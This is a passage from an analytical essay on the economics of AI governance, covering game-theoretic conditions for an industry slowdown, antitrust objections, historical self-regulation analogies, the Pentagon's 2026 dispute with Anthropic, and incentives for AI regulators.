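With these payoffs the right-hand side is 2/4, so δ must be at least 0.5 if each developer detects cheating after one round, and at least 0.71 if detection takes two. A developer with a δ of 0.6 would earn 7.5 by waiting. By cheating, it would earn 6.5 if its rival noticed after one round and 8.9 if its rival noticed after two.

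A slowdown is harder to sustain with more developers. Suppose five companies share a total reward that stays at 6 if all wait and 2 if all race, while a company that races alone still earns 5. Each company then gets only 1.2 if all wait, so cheating is much more tempting.

The slowdown is even harder to sustain when cheating can win a permanent lead. If a round of undetected racing has probability *w* of giving the cheat such a lead, its rival's threat deters it less, and with *L* = 1 the condition becomes δ ≥ 0.5/(1 − *w*). When *w* is 0.5 or more, the companies can't meet this condition, however patient they are.

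| Situation | Smallest δ at which waiting pays |
|---|---|
| Two companies, cheating seen after one round | 0.50 |
| Two companies, after two rounds | 0.71 |
| Two companies, after four rounds | 0.84 |
| Five companies, after one round | 0.83 |
| Five companies, after two rounds | 0.91 |
| Two companies, after one round, 30% chance of a permanent lead | 0.71 |
| Two companies, after one round, 50% chance of a permanent lead | None |

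The AI industry looks bad on all three counts. It has at least half a dozen serious competitors, many of its leaders think that whoever first automates AI research may stay ahead, and outsiders cannot easily see whether a company is using a new model for research during a 14-day wait. Amodei's embedded evaluators are probably the most useful part of his plan because they would shorten *L*.

Fear of disaster also makes the slowdown easier to sustain. If the companies thought a mutual race was dangerous enough to be worth −3 to each of them, δ would need to be only 0.25. If racing alone also looked dangerous enough to be worth less than 3, each company would wait as long as its rival did, without any threat of retaliation. But companies count only the harm a disaster does to them, so they will fear it less than the public should.

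Amodei hopes competition can reward caution. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Recruits are what Olson calls a selective incentive, because only the careful company gets them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that some candidates cite a safety practice just to fit in. The incentive also works better for practices that do little to weaken a company's competitive position, since a recruit who admires Anthropic for waiting may still leave if waiting makes it the fourth-best laboratory.

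### The case that it is a cartel

Economists use the same algebra to explain price-fixing. Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that cartels tend to fail when members can secretly cut their prices, so a lasting cartel, like a lasting slowdown, needs few members and quick detection of cheating. Measures that make a slowdown easier to enforce therefore make a cartel easier to enforce too, and critics have reason to ask whether a proposal would produce a slowdown or a cartel.

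David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Erick Erickson, a conservative radio host, has also attacked the slowdown as a cartel. Their case is strong, because the leading company can gain from a slowdown even if AI is perfectly safe. If being first is worth $20 billion a year more than being second, and the leader has a 40 per cent chance of losing its place within a year, an agreement that froze the order for that year would be worth $8 billion to the leader. It might also save the leader $3 billion on training. Even if slower progress cost the company $5 billion in sales, it would come out $6 billion ahead, and its customers would pay for a worse product than competition would have given them.

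Critics can point to Amodei's own statement that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. In a companion newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. The people with the most to gain from a slowdown would judge how dangerous AI is, and so how long the slowdown should last.

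Officials were also critical. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, though he was giving his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Amodei had asked only for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety conversations. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

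Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under it, seeking an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports instead of leaked emails. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and treats Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had said that some conversations would need a waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and his policy chief said that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. The plaintiffs treat this as proof that the companies knew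 the risk and went ahead.

The companies have a reasonable defence, because the law protects lobbying for regulation, and an executive who praises a rival's essay hasn't necessarily agreed to do anything. The complaint doesn't allege that their safety concerns are fake, but sincerity may not help them much. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, and argued that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because the Sherman Act doesn't let rivals decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public.

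Companies have used safety standards against competitors before. In the 1970s, an executive at the leading maker of a boiler safety device helped an engineering society draft a letter that made a new competitor's device look unsafe. His company's salesmen then showed the letter to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982.

### What separates a safety agreement from a cartel

An AI safety agreement should slow dangerous capabilities while leaving companies to compete on safety. It doesn't need to cover prices, customers, wages or products already on sale. Two cases from the car industry involved the opposite kind of agreement, which held back improvements that protected outsiders. In 1969 the American government accused the big carmakers of having conspired since the 1950s to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission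 fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

It also matters whether the agreement limits speed or ability. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on a scale of ability, its nearest rival scores 80, and each gains 20 points a year. If both companies agree to halve their speed, the leader will still be 20 points ahead in two years. If they instead agree on a ceiling of 110 until safeguards improve, both will be at 110 by then, and the leader will have lost its advantage. A ceiling like the one Altman and Brockman want is therefore less suspicious when the leader proposes it, provided that followers and newcomers are free to reach it.

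Amodei's waiting period applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so its effect depends on what a regulator compares them with. If the comparison is with the best model anyone has, the wait slows only the leader. If it is with the developer's own previous model, the wait also slows a follower that is merely catching up, which helps the leader stay ahead.

Other features of Amodei's plan don't look much like a cartel's. The plan invites inspectors in and permits them to report incidents, which price-fixers rarely do. Mowshowitz also quotes Amodei as opposing any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. A company that mainly wanted to protect its profits would probably ask for weaker liability, though Anthropic's leaked draft is a reason for caution.

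The companies may not need a new antitrust exemption for much of their proposed coordination. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption but would welcome guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department reviews a plan in advance. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse".

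That seems too harsh for agreements on speed, rather than on sharing test results. In a review letter, the department states only what it intends to do, and customers can still sue for triple damages. Companies with good lawyers may therefore refuse to discuss a joint delay, however worried they are. One of the Chamber's experts also doubted that the engineers' case lets agencies weigh safety against lost competition at all.

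The Defense Production Act offers a better model than a general antitrust exemption. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among rivals for national defence, and officials used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Before an agreement takes effect, the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive one couldn't achieve the same purpose. Officials attend the meetings, the companies keep records, and the agreement expires after a fixed period. Members get a defence against antitrust suits only for what they do within its terms. An AI version could cover waiting periods, capability limits and incident reports, publish its minutes, and be open to any developer that reaches the frontier. Customers could still sue over anything else the companies agreed to do.

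The simplest solution is for Congress to set the waiting period itself. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem disappears. A legal penalty can also deter companies that would be too impatient to keep a private agreement. If fines reduce a lone racer's payoff by an average of 2 in each round, *T* falls from 5 to 3 and a company gains no more by racing alone than by waiting. The fines would have to be large, though. At the FRONTIER Act's rate of $1 million a day, a company that ignored a 90-day wait would owe $90 million, which is very little compared with a lead worth $20 billion a year.

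### Chemical makers and nuclear operators

The American chemical industry tried to police itself after the 1984 leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. From 1989 its main trade association required members to adopt codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public, under a programme called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared members' plants with non-members' between 1987 and 1996. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong, and after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

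King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties, which let firms free ride by enjoying the programme's good name without doing the work. Members and non-members may differ in ways that the study missed, but later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this and found that Responsible Care raised plants' toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16 per cent. In another paper, however, they found that it cut accidents by more than two-thirds. One plausible reason is that an explosion harms the company's own plant and workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. An AI company might likewise keep a promise to protect its model weights from thieves more faithfully than a promise to slow down.

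The nuclear operators did better. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company with a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees describes its history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO sent experienced engineers to inspect and grade each plant, then showed the grades to all the chief executives at a private annual meeting, where none of them wanted to have the worst grade. The industry's insurer also took INPO's judgement into account. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following decade, but the federal regulator was also tightening its rules, so the improvement can't be credited to INPO alone.

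The main reason for the difference, which Rees's title refers to, is that the operators believed another bad accident anywhere could close all their plants, so each had a selfish interest in how the worst one was run. Even that wasn't enough by itself. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a damning report to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked much better once the government had shown that it could shut a plant. Karpf makes the same point about Amodei's comparison with supervisors who work inside banks, arguing that they matter only because the government can impose serious penalties.

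| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | The AI slowdown as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who checks** | Mostly the members themselves | Visiting teams inspect and grade every plant | Embedded evaluators at companies that accept them |
| **Cost of cheating** | No explicit penalty | Shame before peers, trouble with the insurer, possible closure | Bad publicity |
| **Competition between members** | Strong | Weak, since most were local monopolies | Very strong |

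Competition is the largest obstacle to copying INPO. An electricity company in Pennsylvania lost nothing by teaching one in California how to run a reactor, and could usually pass the cost of safety on to its customers. An AI company that shares what it knows may help a rival take its business. But AI developers, like reactor operators, also suffer to some extent for each other's failures. The Hugging Face attack brought calls for stricter rules on all of them, and a worse incident could easily lead governments to shut down the careful developers along with the careless one.

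### Treaties that enforce themselves

Governments face the same problem as companies because no higher court can make them keep their promises. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) analyzes which treaties can survive without one. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett concludes that such treaties can attract many members when cooperation adds little to what countries would do anyway, but only a few when it would add a lot.

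Suppose, with made-up numbers, that ten countries can each restrain a dangerous technology at a cost of 4, and that each one that does so gives a benefit of 1.5 to all ten. No country will act alone, since it would pay 4 to get 1.5. Three countries acting together each get 4.5 for their 4, so a treaty between them leaves each slightly better off. If one left, the other two would lose money and give up, so each member has a reason to stay. A fourth country would gain 2 after costs by joining, but already gets 4.5 by staying out. The treaty therefore stops at three members and produces a total net gain of 33, compared with 110 if all ten joined.

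The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, avoided this problem, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Barrett's later book, *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gives much of the credit to the treaty's trade rules. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, so staying out became more expensive each time another country joined. From 1990, a fund also paid poorer countries' costs of switching to alternatives.

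It helped the Montreal Protocol that the United States, the largest user of the ozone-depleting chemicals it restricted, had selfish reasons to want it. American officials estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $3 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. They also estimated that restricting the chemicals would be worth far more to the United States than it cost even if no other country did the same. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits and could expect to sell substitutes. The treaty was a very good one even though DuPont was something of a "bootlegger", the public choice term for a supporter of regulation who stands to profit from it.

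An AI treaty has one advantage over an environmental one because it needs few members. The United States and China have most of the leading developers, so a treaty that could keep only two or three members might be enough for a while. But the countries would have to agree on how large the danger is, and each would have to be able to detect cheating by the other. Big data centres are hard to hide, but nobody can see from outside what the computers in them are doing. A Chinese laboratory is unlikely to let an American evaluator work inside it, so *L* is probably longer between governments than between companies.

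### The race with China

Many people object to any American slowdown because they think China would catch up. Amodei shares this worry, so he wants to combine talks with strict controls on selling advanced chips to China. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, much longer than the American lead, so international coordination is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed.

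Competition with China is a serious objection to a long slowdown by one country, but a weak one to a wait of 60 to 90 days. If the American lead were eight months, a wait that delayed American companies by two months would leave them six. The true loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy. A three-year slowdown would be more than four times as long as the lead.

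Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) attacks the race argument. It argues that each government drops safety rules for fear that the other will get ahead, which puts both in more danger without giving either much of a lead. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up lasting safety for such a brief advantage. But a short lead also gives the leading country less time to spend on safety before the other catches up, so the figure supports negotiation more than slowing down alone.

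Abiri also suggests that the race argument persists because it suits technology companies, which would rather not answer to regulators, and politicians, who like a simple story. Public choice theory would predict this. A company that wants to avoid a safety rule is more persuasive when it talks about China than when it talks about its profits. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument false, since a self-interested company will use true arguments as readily as bad ones.

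Trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join the ozone treaty, and chip controls could do the same for an AI treaty, but only if joining brought relief from them. Under Amodei's plan to keep the controls while seeking cooperation, China would face them whether or not it cooperated, so they give it no reason to sign. Offering chips in return for inspections would give it a reason. It would also shorten the lead that makes room for a modest slowdown, so the United States would have to be confident that the inspections worked before it sold many chips. The two governments have begun with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is much less demanding because neither has to give up anything it wants to keep.

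## Government agencies as interested parties: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Legal waiting periods, licensed auditors and AI treaties all depend on government enforcement. But governments also buy AI and use it in war, so officials may want things from a developer that have nothing to do with safety. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic for limiting how the military could use its models.

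### An ultimatum over two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company thought that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The limits were purely contractual. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could neither see what the military asked Claude nor shut the model down.

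In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its limits on military use. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use, even though the second implied that the military needed it.

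Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, dropped or banned Claude within days. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

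### Why two courts disagreed

Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The case concerned a 2010 law that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo, written three days after Hegseth announced the ban, which warned of hidden backdoors. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it did not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin held that the ban was unlawful retaliation for speech, that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first, and that Hegseth had skipped steps the law required.

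She also found the designation hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's conduct. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, the official who had written the memo sent Amodei updated contract language and told him "I think we are very close here". By April, according to press reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

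On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The designation rested on a 2018 procurement law that covers manipulation by any person, not only an adversary, which made the government's case easier. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that Claude posed a security risk the law covered, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* adds that the majority found no breach of the Constitution, because weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's job.

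At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Both descriptions fit every large AI model. If they are enough to exclude a supplier, the Secretary can exclude any AI company he likes and choose which ones for other reasons. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

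In April, the appeals judges refused to suspend the designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military supplies during a conflict. That comparison leaves out the effect on every other developer that was deciding whether to put safety limits in its own contracts.

Anthropic filed its petition on 13 October. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by late November, so the Pentagon could still keep Claude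 out of its systems.

### A customer that can punish

The Pentagon had a reasonable complaint. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer 2026) argues that a company can criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical software creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Voters have no way to remove Amodei, as they could a president who fights a war badly. The Pentagon also said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested officers call the company in real time for exceptions to its limits, which would be a bad way to run an operation.

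All this is a good reason to buy from another company, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* notes that the Pentagon did more than wind down the relationship. Ending the agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million, but the company presented evidence that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions.

A buyer with several suppliers can gain by making refusal that expensive, even if it loses a good product, because the other suppliers will notice. The super PAC that attacked Alex Bores seems to have reasoned the same way about legislators. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the concerns it had, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Competition made the threat more effective, since a developer that insisted on limits could expect a rival to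 replace it.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists fifteen briefs from outsiders supporting Anthropic and one, Thayer's, supporting the government. Employees of OpenAI and Google signed one of the fifteen in a personal capacity. Industry trade associations filed another, though some of their members might have won Anthropic's customers. Those members also had an interest in limiting a power that a future Secretary could use against them.

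The Pentagon acted as a customer when it asked for fewer restrictions and as something like a regulator when it declared Anthropic a danger. It was also a rival of sorts, because both wanted final authority over what Claude could be used for. A federal safety agency would report to the same president as the Pentagon.

### What do officials want?

William Niskanen, an economist who had worked at the Pentagon, argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that officials try to maximise their budgets, since pay, staff and prestige tend to grow with them. An agency usually knows what its work costs, while the legislature doesn't, so the agency can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If *Q* safety tests are worth 10*Q* − *Q*²/2 million dollars to Congress and each test costs $6 million, Congress would do best to buy four, which cost $24 million and are worth $32 million. The agency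 can instead offer eight for $48 million, which is what eight are worth to Congress, so the agency ends up twice as big as it should be and Congress gains nothing from it.

Officials cared less about the size of their budgets than Niskanen supposed. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found in 1989 that American civil servants' pay rose little when their agencies grew. Niskanen later gave more weight to the part of a budget that officials can spend as they please.

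Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that members of Congress can't watch every agency, so they require agencies to announce their plans, hear objections, produce evidence and defend themselves in court. The groups that helped pass a law can then learn early if an agency is departing from it, and challenge the agency. Without such procedures, an agency tends to follow whoever has the easiest access to its staff. The steps that Hegseth skipped were procedures of this kind. They worked in California because Anthropic had a private reason to complain and a judge was willing to listen, but they helped the company much less in Washington, where it made a similar complaint and lost.

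In the early 1960s, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries. The episode made the FDA famous. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Daniel Carpenter argues that FDA officials have guarded this reputation ever since, because doctors, companies and legislators defer to an agency they respect.

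Officials who want to protect their reputation fear visible mistakes more than hidden ones. If they approve a drug that kills people, the public can see whom to blame, but if they delay a good drug, few of the people who die without it will be identified. In medicine, this can make a regulator too cautious. For an AI model that might cause a catastrophe, the same caution could be useful, as long as the public knows the agency tested the model and would hold the agency responsible.

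The jobs officials hope to get next also affect how they treat firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. But in a 2015 study of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), deHaan and colleagues found that those who later joined law firms that defend companies had generally been tougher in their cases. A lawyer can impress a future employer by winning a difficult case, whereas an examiner who rejects an application mostly annoys the applicant. So whether officials who hope to move to industry are soft on it depends on what they can do in their current job to impress future employers.

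Finding a danger that a developer missed could help or hurt a researcher who tests AI models. It demonstrates a skill that developers pay for, but only if other people hear about it. If the finding stays private, the researcher gets little credit and the developer may still resent it.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The main federal body for testing AI models is small and belongs to the Commerce Department, which set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The Commerce Secretary said at the time that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). By November 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

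The center tests models before release, but only under voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements and that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated theirs from 2024. A developer that disliked the results could presumably stop cooperating, so the center has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

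The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If a skilled researcher costs $400,000 a year in salary and overheads, that would pay for 25 researchers and leave nothing for computers. Niskanen's worry about bloated agencies hardly seems to apply here. OpenAI has publicly asked for the center to get more money, and Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributes the center's survival of Elon Musk's cuts to government to support from the technology industry, pressure from Congress and the staff's expertise.

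Companies may sincerely want competent testers, especially for military and biological risks that they can't assess alone. But a friendly tester with no power to block anything also lets them advertise that the government has examined their models. An agency whose survival depends on the companies' support has a reason not to surprise them.

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's theory explains the center's troubles best. The executive branch created the center without a statute of its own, so officials can change its purpose with little warning. In June 2026 they told it to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out a new executive order, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes. By November its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials. Defenders think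 this arrangement could bring the center more attention and money. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings that embarrass the industry, or use them for political ends.

The center has also struggled to keep a director. In April the administration hired one and fired him within days. Mitchell reports that it had planned to appoint a former Anthropic researcher and then changed its mind. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of the center's parent institute has been filling in.

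Companies can see which officials have power. When Amazon had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, its point of contact was the Treasury Secretary, who does not directly oversee AI testing (Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026)). Bypassing the center would be more embarrassing if it had a reputation like the FDA's, but it can hardly build one without publishing its work.

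In June, a House committee approved a bill that would write the center into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This would make the center harder to abolish, but it would protect the center's findings only if the law also set out who may see them and when.

### Is AI regulation itself unsafe?

Some people concerned about AI risk conclude from this kind of record that governments should stay out. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) uses public choice theory to argue that leaders will neglect the risk of an AI catastrophe, much as they neglect climate change and public debt, because most of the harm would fall outside their own country and after they have left office. It argues that leaders have much stronger reasons to race other countries for military AI, and to protect organised groups such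 as copyright holders and unionised drivers from competition.

His main precedent is nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian power while building enough weapons to threaten civilisation. He also thinks safety campaigners would lose control of any law they got passed. The environmental movement of the 1970s was very successful, but the reviews it secured for new projects now hold up solar and wind farms. When Sam Altman testified to the Senate in 2023 about the dangers of AI, one senator replied that his biggest nightmare was the effect on jobs.

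Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had recently left OpenAI, replied that supporters of regulation know it often goes wrong, but want to try it because they expect an unregulated race to end even worse. He doesn't support regulation in general, but at minimum he would require companies to tell the public what their internal models can do and publish the argument for why they are safe. His most ambitious proposal would put all research on human-level AI in a single United Nations project. He likes the idea of a pause because a simple rule is harder for companies to corrupt than a complicated system of tests and exemptions.

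The surgery comparison works only if the risk of catastrophe is very high. Richard Ngo, a researcher who also took part in the discussion, warned that somebody who puts the risk at 10 per cent may reasonably fear that strict regulation would bring totalitarianism, or leave the work to governments that are worse at controlling AI than companies are. His objection applies mostly to drastic measures. A duty to publish safety arguments would be worth trying even if the risk were much lower than Kokotajlo thinks, because it gives officials little power to abuse.

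The commenter cousin_it asked why anyone who distrusts short-sighted governments would entrust the future to companies that care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that companies take better account of the future than governments do. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust his soil, because a buyer would then pay less for the farm, whereas a politician about to leave office has nothing to sell. cousin_it replied that this argument proves too much, because if elected officials cared only about themselves, they would obey the highest bidder on every subject and democracy would be pointless.

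Tabarrok is right that owners can profit from looking ahead. But the price of a farm reflects only what happens to its owner. If the farmer's chemicals poison a river, the people downstream are harmed, and the farm may sell for just as much.

Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion can raise its value by $20 billion by skipping some safety work. Skipping it adds a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would destroy the company and cost the world $50 trillion. The company's expected loss is $10 billion, less than its gain, so it skips the work, however far into the future its shareholders look. The expected cost to the world is $500 billion.

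An official might care only about Americans and only about her own term. If a quarter of the damage would fall on the United States, the expected cost to Americans is $125 billion. If a fifth of the danger falls within her term, she counts $25 billion, which exceeds the company's $20 billion gain, so she would stop the company. If only a tenth does, she counts $12.5 billion and would let it go ahead. Short-sighted governments can therefore make better decisions than far-sighted companies, but only when the danger is large and fairly close.

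Tabarrok's better point is that an official may not weigh the danger at all. If she wants a weapon sooner, or her donors want a rival banned, she may use a safety power for that instead. The Pentagon dispute supports his prediction that governments will put military uses first. But it only weakly supports leaving AI unregulated, because the Pentagon needed no AI safety law to threaten Anthropic. It used its power as a buyer, two procurement laws and an old statute on defence production, all of which it would still have if Congress never regulated AI.

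Governments do pay some attention to catastrophic risk. In the month Tabarrok's essay appeared, the Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher known for worrying about loss of control, as head of AI safety at its new institute. Two years later the institute had a new name and no permanent director. The appointment shows that officials sometimes care about more than their short-term interests, but a safety policy that depends on who holds office may not last.

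### Why a regulator would bother to regulate

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models the same problem mathematically from the regulator's side. It simulates three populations: users, who decide whether to trust an AI product; developers, who decide whether to build it safely; and regulators, who decide whether to enforce the rules or cut corners. Members of each population tend to copy whichever of their peers is doing best. This approach, called evolutionary game theory, doesn't assume that anyone is perfectly rational or well informed.

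Let *x* be the share of users who trust the product and *y* the share of developers who build safely. Regulating costs *c*, and punishing an unsafe developer costs a further *v*. If regulators get the same funding whether they do their job or not, a regulator that enforces the rules comes out ahead of one that doesn't by

−*c* − *x*(1 − *y*)*v*

This is always negative, so regulators learn to do nothing. Heavier penalties for developers don't help, because nobody imposes them.

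One remedy is to pay regulators a reward *r* for each unsafe developer they catch, which changes the expression to

−*c* + *x*(1 − *y*)(*r* − *v*)

Another is for users to avoid AI products whose regulator has a bad record. The regulator's funding, *b*, comes only when people use the product, so a lazy regulator now loses it. The advantage of enforcing becomes

−*c* + *bx* + *x*(1 − *y*)(*r* − *v*)

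The table uses values from the model's simulations, with *b* = 4 and *v* = 0.5, and assumes that every user is willing to trust the product. The cost *c* is 0.5 except in the last row, and *r* is zero except in the second.

| | Regulator's gain from enforcing if all developers are unsafe | If all developers are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed funding | −1 | −0.5 |
| Reward of 2 per unsafe developer caught | +1 | −0.5 |
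| Users react to the regulator's record | +3 | +3.5 |
| Users react, but regulating costs 5 | −1.5 | −1 |

Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers works only while there are enough of them to catch. With a reward of 2, regulators gain from enforcing only if more than a third of developers are unsafe. Developers save 0.5 by cutting corners and lose 1.5 if caught, so they behave safely only if more than a third of regulators enforce. This can create a cycle in which regulators crack down, developers behave safely, regulators relax, and developers start cutting corners again. The study of "vigilant" incentives for private regulators, which shares three authors with this one, found a similar weakness in bounties.

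Users who react to a regulator's record give it a reason to stay alert even when every developer is behaving. But their reactions can't make regulation work if it costs the regulator more than it brings in. Testing a frontier model takes expensive computers and people whom developers also want to hire, so Alalawi and colleagues recommend investing in public expertise and telling users which regulators are reliable.

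However, the model simply assumes that users are discerning. Most customers have as little reason to study a regulator's record as most voters have to study AI policy. In the version with discerning users, they can only trust conditionally or not use AI at all, which leaves out people who would trust any AI product that seemed useful. Users may also have little reason to react if a product works well for them but endangers strangers.

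Large customers are more promising because a bank or hospital chain buys enough AI to justify the effort, and a government buys even more. The Pentagon was among the customers best placed to reward a careful developer, but it used its position to demand fewer limits.

### Designing an agency that officials will run

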